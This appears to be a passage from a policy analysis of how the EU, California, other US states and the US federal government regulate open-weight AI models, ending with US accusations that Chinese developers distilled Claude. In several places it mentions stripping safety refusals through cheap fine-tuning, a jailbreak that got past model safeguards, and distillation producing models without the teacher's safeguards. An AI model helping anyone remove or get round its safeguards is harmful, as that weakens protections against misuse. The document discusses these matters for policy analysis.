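Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) narrow the exemption further. A licence doesn't count as open source if it forbids commercial use or requires users above a certain size to get separate permission. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open would not qualify because of its conditions for large companies. A developer also loses the exemption if its own paid service is the only way to use the model. It may still sell optional support, verify users for security reasons and forbid uses that would endanger the public.

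People who modify a model usually have no duties under these rules. They count as the developer of a new model only if they change the model significantly, and the Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training computation. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. Someone who removes a model's refusals using little computation therefore doesn't legally become the developer of a new model.

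Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the official text of 27 July keeps the exemption and its limit for systemic risk. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

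Developers of small open models gained a little from the exemption because it saves them some paperwork. The exemption is unlikely to persuade anyone to publish a model they would otherwise sell. In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, regulation makes a strong developer open its model only if falling short of the requirements is expensive, and the documentation that the exemption waives is cheap compared with losing subscribers. Mistral and the large American developers gained more from the general weakening of the draft, which helped closed models as much as open ones.

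### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and cost more than $100 million in computing. No open-weight model available at the time had used that much computing, but the next generation might have.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the weights against theft and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred it from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon or damage of at least $500 million. Outside auditors would have checked compliance each year. Firms that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to identify their customers. The bill would also have spread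 computing power more widely through CalCompute, a public cloud that Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) counted among the bill's main benefits.

Legislators changed the bill several times, partly to answer open developers.

| Subject | February 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 operations, or similar ability | 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
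| Shutdown duty | Could be read as covering every copy, whoever held it | Only copies that the developer controls |
| Modified copies | Original developer responsible for most of them | Someone else takes over after fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety, on pain of perjury | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | New state agency | Board of nine members |
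| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Mostly after harm, or if a threat is imminent |

The shutdown duty in the first version of SB 1047 looked like the recall law in the economic theory section, which no open developer could obey. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the duty in the final version covered only models that developers "directly control". Meta would therefore not have had to recall a copy from someone's computer.

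Modified copies were still a serious problem for open developers. If a user spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that the result didn't enable a critical harm. Training away a model's refusals costs far less than that, so this duty would have covered nearly every modification by criminals.

Some opponents exaggerated when they said SB 1047 would end open-source AI. The bill required only reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety, and a developer could have prepared by training the model to be dangerous and measuring the result before publishing it, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for weights that a developer cannot recall after release, so a cautious company might have kept a model closed rather than become the first test case.

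### Who took which side in California

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. Two prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Neither was selling an AI model. In late August 2024 Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill, although his company xAI was training models large enough to come under it. He had warned about AI for years. He was also suing OpenAI, so its opposition to the bill may not have bothered him.

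Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing models by making them responsible for how other people used those models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set rules about national security. Andreessen Horowitz said that start-ups would suffer, although few of them could spend $100 million training a model. Its better argument was that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly, since those that build on Meta's models would lose out if Meta stopped publishing them.

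Many open-source developers made the same point, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face criticised the bill in joint comments. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, partly because of how it treated open-source models. Lofgren and Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they had both expert constituents and a local industry to consider. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

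Anthropic took a position between the two sides. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected mainly to the new state agency and to penalties for developers whose models had not yet harmed anyone. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He said he wasn't certain, and he never fully endorsed the bill. Anthropic's changes protected all large developers and didn't particularly disadvantage developers of open models.

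### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting and applied strict standards to basic functions. He wrote that any regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

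Newsom didn't mention open models in his veto message, although they had been central to the campaign against SB 1047. His first objection, that the bill left out small but dangerous models, might have worried supporters of open models. A law that covered such small models would apply to many more open developers, including ones that couldn't afford to comply.

His second objection resembles the one France, Germany and Italy made, that risks come from applications. Regulating applications appeals to open developers because most of the duties fall on whoever uses the model. But it does little to stop someone who downloads a model to commit a crime and does not intend to follow the rules.

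Newsom rejected one of OpenAI's main arguments, that states should leave the matter to Congress, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". But he opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024) thanked him and said the bill would have endangered the state's position as a global centre of innovation. Like the European ministers, Newsom had a home industry to protect that included both open and closed developers.

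### Can regulatory capture explain the opposition?

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen's firm. Their opposition seems to count against Andreessen's version of the capture theory, according to which large AI companies want safety laws that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. SB 1047 seems to be the kind of law they would want if that were true. Its first version included a shutdown duty that closed developers could obey but open developers might not have been able to, and even the final version would have been harder on Meta than on OpenAI or Google.

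A company profits from an expensive rule only if its rivals lose enough business as a result, and SB 1047 exempted nearly all small rivals. OpenAI would have had to pay for audits and risk penalties to burden Google, Anthropic and possibly Meta. Even a purely selfish company could have decided that this wasn't worth it. The case therefore counts against the claim that large developers welcome safety laws in general, but self-interest can still explain why most of them opposed this one.

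Supporters of the capture theory can reply that these companies did want regulation, but wanted it to be federal or weaker. The federal explanation fits part of OpenAI's record. OpenAI asked for a federal licensing agency in 2023, and *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it has since been pushing Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. But if OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 only because it was a state bill, it should have welcomed strong federal rules. Instead, Altman lobbied against federal approval of new models in June 2026. OpenAI also endorsed an Illinois state law that year.

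There is more evidence that the companies wanted weaker rules. Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois, and that the one OpenAI backed would limit developers' liability for catastrophes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals failed, while those resembling what companies already did became law.

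However, almost any company prefers weak rules to strong ones, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of regulatory capture. The theory is more useful when it predicts that companies will seek rules that hurt their rivals. If developers of closed models had been waiting for a better way to restrict open models, the laws they endorsed after 2024 should have included such restrictions.

Corporate Europe Observatory uses "capture" differently, saying that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large American companies captured the AI Act by weakening it. That charge fits the general meaning of capture, and the record in both Europe and California gives it some support. But it is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's charge, and someone who uses whichever of the two is convenient could call any law capture.

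### How later state laws treat open developers

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, and a Massachusetts bill is still under negotiation.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | What mattered to open developers | Developers that backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No shutdown duty | Anthropic |
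| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Similar, with faster incident reports | Legislators dropped a ban on unsafe releases | Anthropic |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Similar, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Auditors check compliance with safety plans | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Massachusetts, Senate version (pending) | Similar, plus outside evaluations every 120 days | Evaluators judge the danger but can't stop a release | Anthropic |

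None of the three enacted laws requires developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which CSIS describes as one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions. SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the California Assembly's analysis, a smaller company with a model that large can publish a shorter report but must still tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that releases its model weights openly can meet these requirements without controlling what happens to the weights afterwards.

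Wiener also wrote SB 53. Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, reports that Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse it. Critics thought it too weak. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, argues that officials have no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

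New York's first draft was harder on open developers. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* describes a clause that would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. A company with a closed model could have met this standard partly by monitoring its users, which a company that publishes weights can't do. According to CSIS, an earlier version also covered models made by distillation if they cost at least $5 million, probably because of DeepSeek's R1. That clause could have covered cheap open models below the main threshold.

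Legislators dropped both clauses before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, had opposed the bill. Its members include many universities, some of which had partnerships with AI companies. In the best-known example, Northeastern University's partner was Anthropic, which Terms.Law lists as a supporter of the New York law, so the partnership doesn't suggest that the company bought the university's opposition.

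Illinois is the clearest case of OpenAI accepting regulation. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 there after opposing similar bills elsewhere. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which a few large states can agree on a standard if Congress won't set a national one. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, warns that such laws also affect small companies that build on the largest models.

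Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a law that an open developer can obey, so their endorsements don't show closed developers using state law to shut out open rivals. They may have hoped for harsher treatment of open models and settled for less, but their disagreements over state bills have mostly been about how much outsiders should inspect the largest companies, whether their models are open or closed.

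### The rival Massachusetts bills

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed most openly in Massachusetts, where by July 2026 they had endorsed rival versions of a frontier safety bill. The state Senate then went further than even Anthropic's version, which called for independent tests every six months. *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) requires large developers to hire independent evaluators at least once every 120 days and to publish the results, with redactions for security. The evaluators must consider what a model can do and how well the developer's safeguards work.

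This could embarrass an open developer, because evaluators who assume that users will remove the safeguards would probably rate an open model as riskier than an equally capable closed one. But Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development, so the developer could still publish the weights after a bad report.

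Developers would also have to report on models they use internally, if those are much more capable than anything they have released. This affects companies that keep their strongest models private, as the leading closed developers do, and does not restrict open release. Anthropic was therefore asking for a duty that would fall heavily on itself, and also on OpenAI and Google. Small competitors with cheap open models would escape it, so the proposal is hard to see as an attack on them. Anthropic may still expect to benefit from its reputation for safety or to find the inspections easier than its rivals would.

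OpenAI argues that the Massachusetts evaluations would delay models that could help defenders against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. But the clauses that create the evaluations don't require a developer to wait for one before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the work of doing them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Google also opposes the Senate's text, while Encode and the Secure AI Project support it.

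Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), had already objected to a milder version that required only a yearly audit. They wrote that no credible system of AI auditors exists yet, and asked Massachusetts to study the idea first, as Virginia is doing. This is a reasonable concern, and the Senate's text gives the attorney general a year to plan standards and funding for evaluators. They also said the burden would be worst for small businesses and start-ups, although the audit applied only to large frontier developers.

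The Senate put these rules into an economic development bill, and the House passed its own version without any AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the bill will die unless the two chambers agree on a text by 5 January 2027.

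## What the US government decided

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so federal policy on open weights has come from reports, executive orders and export controls. Officials can issue these quickly and without a vote, and the public often learns who influenced these decisions only from anonymous sources.

### Support for open models under two presidents

President Biden ordered a study of powerful open-weight models in October 2023. NTIA, the agency that collected the 326 public comments, published its conclusions in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to keep gathering evidence and act if the risks grew. Fortune (2024) quoted Alan Davidson, the Commerce Department official in charge, on "the importance of open systems". Most commenters had wanted this result, and it also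 suited the leading closed developers, which hadn't asked for restrictions.

The Biden administration made a similar choice in January 2025, when it limited exports of the most powerful models' weights. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models. *Trump Plans About Face on Some US AI Policies* describes a summary, seen by Reuters, that combined support for open-weight development with a drive to export American AI. Open models could become standards around the world, so the administration wanted them to be American. Open developers and chip makers therefore had the president's support a year before they published their July letter.

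### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. Concern about the model led to Executive Order 14409. Trump declined to sign an earlier draft of the order that would have given the government 90 days with a new model. On 2 June he signed a version with a limit of 30 days.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Press reports usually count the 30 days back from public release, which can come later than the release to partners.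 The order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence.

OpenAI got more of what it wanted from the order than Anthropic did. Altman was lobbying that month against requiring approval for new models, and the order made the process voluntary. Amodei wanted mandatory tests that also covered biological weapons and misalignment, neither of which counts towards the order's threshold.

The order did not distinguish between open and closed models. An open-weight model good enough at hacking would have qualified, so officials must have decided on the exemption in the two months that followed.

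### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a reported jailbreak, a way for users to get past the safeguards. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), Anthropic had to take both models offline for everyone, including Americans. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research group, called the ban "chaotic".

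Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let selected companies and agencies use Mythos again. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

Two days before the ban, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that independent tests showed to be dangerous. The government then blocked his company's models without such tests. No other company had publicly asked for the ban, and any rival that gained customers from it had less than three weeks to do so.

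Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. The Defense Department had been fighting since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, says his record gives people little reason to trust his motives but accepts that the controls may have been legitimate.

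OpenAI's experience suggests that the feud wasn't the whole explanation. OpenAI had a Defense Department contract and no comparable quarrel, yet on 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The export controls could take Fable 5 offline because Anthropic held the weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that such controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at certain chokepoints.

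### Choosing who may use a new model

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had decided for themselves which organisations could use their most powerful hacking models. In July, two people told CNBC that the White House had begun making that choice, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One of them said the companies would need explicit approval for their partners in future. The administration had also just launched "Gold Eagle", a programme in which government and industry find and repair software flaws together. A source said that under the programme, the White House would decide which companies could use new models.

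A White House official denied this and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This may be true as a matter of law. But Altman had told customers that GPT-5.6 was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and OpenAI had good reason to agree after what had happened to Anthropic.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress criticised the arrangement as a licensing system in all but name, as did *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation.

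Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable, so officials who control it can use it to reward friends and put pressure on companies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. It offers no evidence that this has happened. There is also a security reason for choosing the first users, since hospitals and banks need time to repair their systems before criminals get the same tool.

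Once a model's weights are public, nobody can make this choice, including the government. Officials who cared only about keeping control should therefore have wanted to restrict open models too. But they lost little control by leaving open models alone in 2026, because the strongest models were still closed.

### The push to ban Chinese models

In 2025, officials considered several restrictions on Chinese open models. Axios reported that the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an official warning about Chinese developers. The White House also looked at an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

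Officials who wanted to keep regulation from holding back innovation stopped all of these. One influential official, Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House by July 2026, and officials who saw China mainly as a security threat had become more vocal. Moonshot AI then announced Kimi K3.

Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent the next weeks debating what to do. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, lists sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. It doesn't say which official favoured which measure. An earlier Times report, described in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, said the White House preferred bans on specific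 models to a general one.

People disagree about whether American developers of closed models asked for a ban. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories "or their allies" brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about a ban on Chinese models, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

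These accounts can all be true, because a company can ask for sanctions on one Chinese developer without asking for a ban, and Brockman spoke only for himself. The Axios source was close to the administration, where opponents of a ban were trying to discredit the idea. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had become an outside adviser, wrote that the closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

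By 24 July officials had found a way to defend open models while attacking Chinese companies. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, praised legitimate distillation for its role in "this open innovation ecosystem". He and Bessent accused Moonshot AI of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and Bessent threatened sanctions for such copying. Anthropic got some of the action it wanted against distillation, and American companies could keep using open models.

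The administration backed away from a ban after what the Times called an outcry from Silicon Valley, and turned to making American models more competitive. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had organised much of the resistance through private calls and messages. Xi Jinping's planned September visit may also have influenced the decision, since people in the industry expected no harsh measures before it. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

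### The August framework

On 4 August officials showed companies the framework that the June order required. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model now had to be closed-source, as well as have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Officials also said that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

The reported framework is the reverse of what Andreessen's version of the capture theory predicted.

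| Kind of model | What the capture theory feared | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest US closed models | Rules their developers can easily meet | Government access before release |
| Weaker US closed models | Costs their developers can't afford | Probably not covered |
| US open models | Restrictions that favour closed rivals | Exempt, though officials may add them later |
| Chinese open models | A ban | Not covered; officials are considering other measures |

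Ramkumar reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. Taking part is voluntary, but executives considered it risky to skip the review in case a problem emerged later. A developer that waited the full 30 days would use up about a quarter of the four-month average lead over open models that Epoch AI measured in early 2026. The actual delay could be shorter, because companies can run their own tests during the review.

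The three companies commented on a draft of these rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nobody has published their comments, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies asked officials to include open models.

Other large companies got what they wanted, so the result still fits Stigler's broader theory. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that staff from Nvidia, which sells chips and publishes open models, took part in the August meetings. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before.

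### Why officials exempted open models

Rivalry with China is the explanation that fits the most evidence. It explains why the 2025 Action Plan supported open models long before Kimi K3 or the companies' letter, and why officials defended American open models in the same week that they threatened Moonshot AI. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wanted the whole world to prefer it, as quoted in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

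This explanation has two difficulties. First, the 24-page national security technology strategy that the White House published in August never mentions open weights, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. This is weak evidence, because the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete. Second, an exemption can also help Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Still, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was never likely to join a voluntary American review, so covering open models would mainly have burdened American developers.

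The exemption gave up little oversight because American open models had limited ability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models didn't yet match the best American ones. British and American government testers had just found that even Kimi K3 was well behind at hacking. But this can't be the whole reason for the exemption, because the framework already applied only to state-of-the-art models, so weaker open models would have escaped it anyway.

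An American company planning to publish a very capable model can't count on the exemption lasting. Mitchell's sources said that officials were considering adding open models to the review later, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that a breakthrough in ability could bring them under review.

The July letter came 11 days before the framework, and the exemption matches what the signatories requested. But Kratsios had already defended open models when the letter appeared, so it can't have created that position. The private lobbying around the letter probably had more influence, and the Times' account connects that lobbying to the retreat from a ban on Chinese models. Nobody has reported comparable evidence about the exemption. Huang's meetings took place early enough to have influenced it, but what he asked for there is not public.

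Hostility to Anthropic is the weakest explanation for the exemption. The framework burdens OpenAI and Google just as much, and officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would be unlikely to have sided with it against Moonshot AI. The conflict with Anthropic may, however, have made officials quicker to use export controls in June.

Tech Brew suggests that officials may have seen no point in reviewing models whose safeguards users can remove, but testers can remove those safeguards before testing. The exemption will be hard to defend on safety grounds once American open models become dangerous enough to matter, because the government can't take published weights offline as it did Fable 5.

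Recent break-ins may also have drawn officials' attention to closed models. Mitchell cites a Hugging Face analysis, published on the day of the August meeting, that found two OpenAI models had carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days during testing. But the framework does little about such incidents. It includes no process for companies to report them publicly, according to Axios' September story *Scoop* (2026).

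### What is still secret

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous people who attended meetings. Axios reported in September that even the companies involved were largely relying on memory. Several news organisations report that open models are exempt but describe the exemption differently. Ramkumar wrote that it applied to open models made by American companies, while Axios described a definition that leaves out all open models.

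In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders still couldn't find out, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article. According to Axios, officials haven't clearly defined "state of the art" even for the companies.

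The secrecy means that open developers do not know when their exemption would end. A developer may spend a year and hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, then learn that officials consider it too capable to publish without a review. Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but sees none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

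### What Congress may take up

Senior officials were still debating possible safeguards in mid-September, after months of almost daily meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Outside the government, supporters of American open models wanted more than an exemption. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) called for the United States to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a safe harbour, or legal protection, for American developers that publish weights.

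Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the party, has asked for hearings on the Fable and Mythos controls, the GPT-5.6 delay and the licensing system it says has emerged. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones. Any use would require public disclosure and court review, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

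The think tank describes two bills from 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A federal duty to shut down dangerous models would revive the dispute over the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Trump could also veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

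Courts may limit what Congress and the president can do about open weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could put a ban into practice.

Companies are already lobbying in case lawmakers try. The Business Software Alliance said in the appeal that Dille reported on 2 December that open-weight models benefit companies across industry.

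## The case against Chinese open models

The August framework left American open models alone, but the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. Critics argue that the Chinese models, unlike Meta's or Mistral's, come from a rival state and are partly copied from American models.

### Why Kimi K3 alarmed Washington

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open would have in October. Within hours it led a public ranking of models that write code for web pages, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It scored 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the scale such rankings normally use, that gap means people would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57 per cent of the time. This was a small lead on one kind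 of task, and government testers found the model well behind at hacking. But no Chinese model had led that ranking before, and Moonshot AI was about to let anyone download Kimi K3.

The United States had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022 to prevent this. Kimi K3 could mean that Chinese developers had learned to manage with fewer chips, or that they had found a way round the restrictions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said they had got round the restrictions. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot AI "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 belongs to a line of Nvidia chips that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

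### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher":

1. The developer collects prompts for tasks the student should learn, such as repairing faulty software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
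4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

In the last step, training reduces a number called the loss:

loss = −[log P(first token) + log P(second token) + …]

P is the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token the student gave a 10 per cent chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90 per cent chance adds only 0.1. As the loss falls, the student's writing becomes more like the teacher's. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude in this way.

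The student model learns ways of reasoning and working through a task from the teacher's answers. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or training data, and its developer still has to build and pay for a model capable of learning from those answers. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards either, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model become dangerous in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects.

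### Ordinary use, broken terms and fraud

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Meta openly described its use of distillation when it released Muse Glimmer in August (Caixin Global, 2026).

Distilling another company's closed model usually breaks a contract, because the leading developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer breaks its rules just by using the service. These breaches are a matter between a company and its customer, and a start-up in California could also commit one by distilling a model.

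Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for large covert campaigns that typically rely on fake accounts, stolen credit cards and stolen passwords. Using a stolen card is a crime, but it is much less clear whether the distillation itself is illegal. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A judgment against a company in Beijing would also be hard to enforce.

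### The accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the committee in April, quoted the accusation. OpenAI said most of the activity came from China and some from Russia. Also in February, Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, reporting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had produced another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

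Anthropic's September report brought the largest numbers:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, but they cover different periods, so the table is a poor ranking of the companies. DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast as Moonshot AI during the two weeks counted. The counts also don't show how many exchanges became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. It says this happened almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, and that Moonshot AI saved at least some of these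 exchanges.

Anthropic has published more evidence than the other accusers. In February it said it had traced accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It also said other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. However, only Anthropic holds the full logs, and it wants the US government to act against these competitors.

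On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar charges against six Chinese developers in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Their support makes the charges more credible, but less so than a wholly separate investigation would, because OpenAI and Anthropic championed the inquiry, according to Caixin Global.

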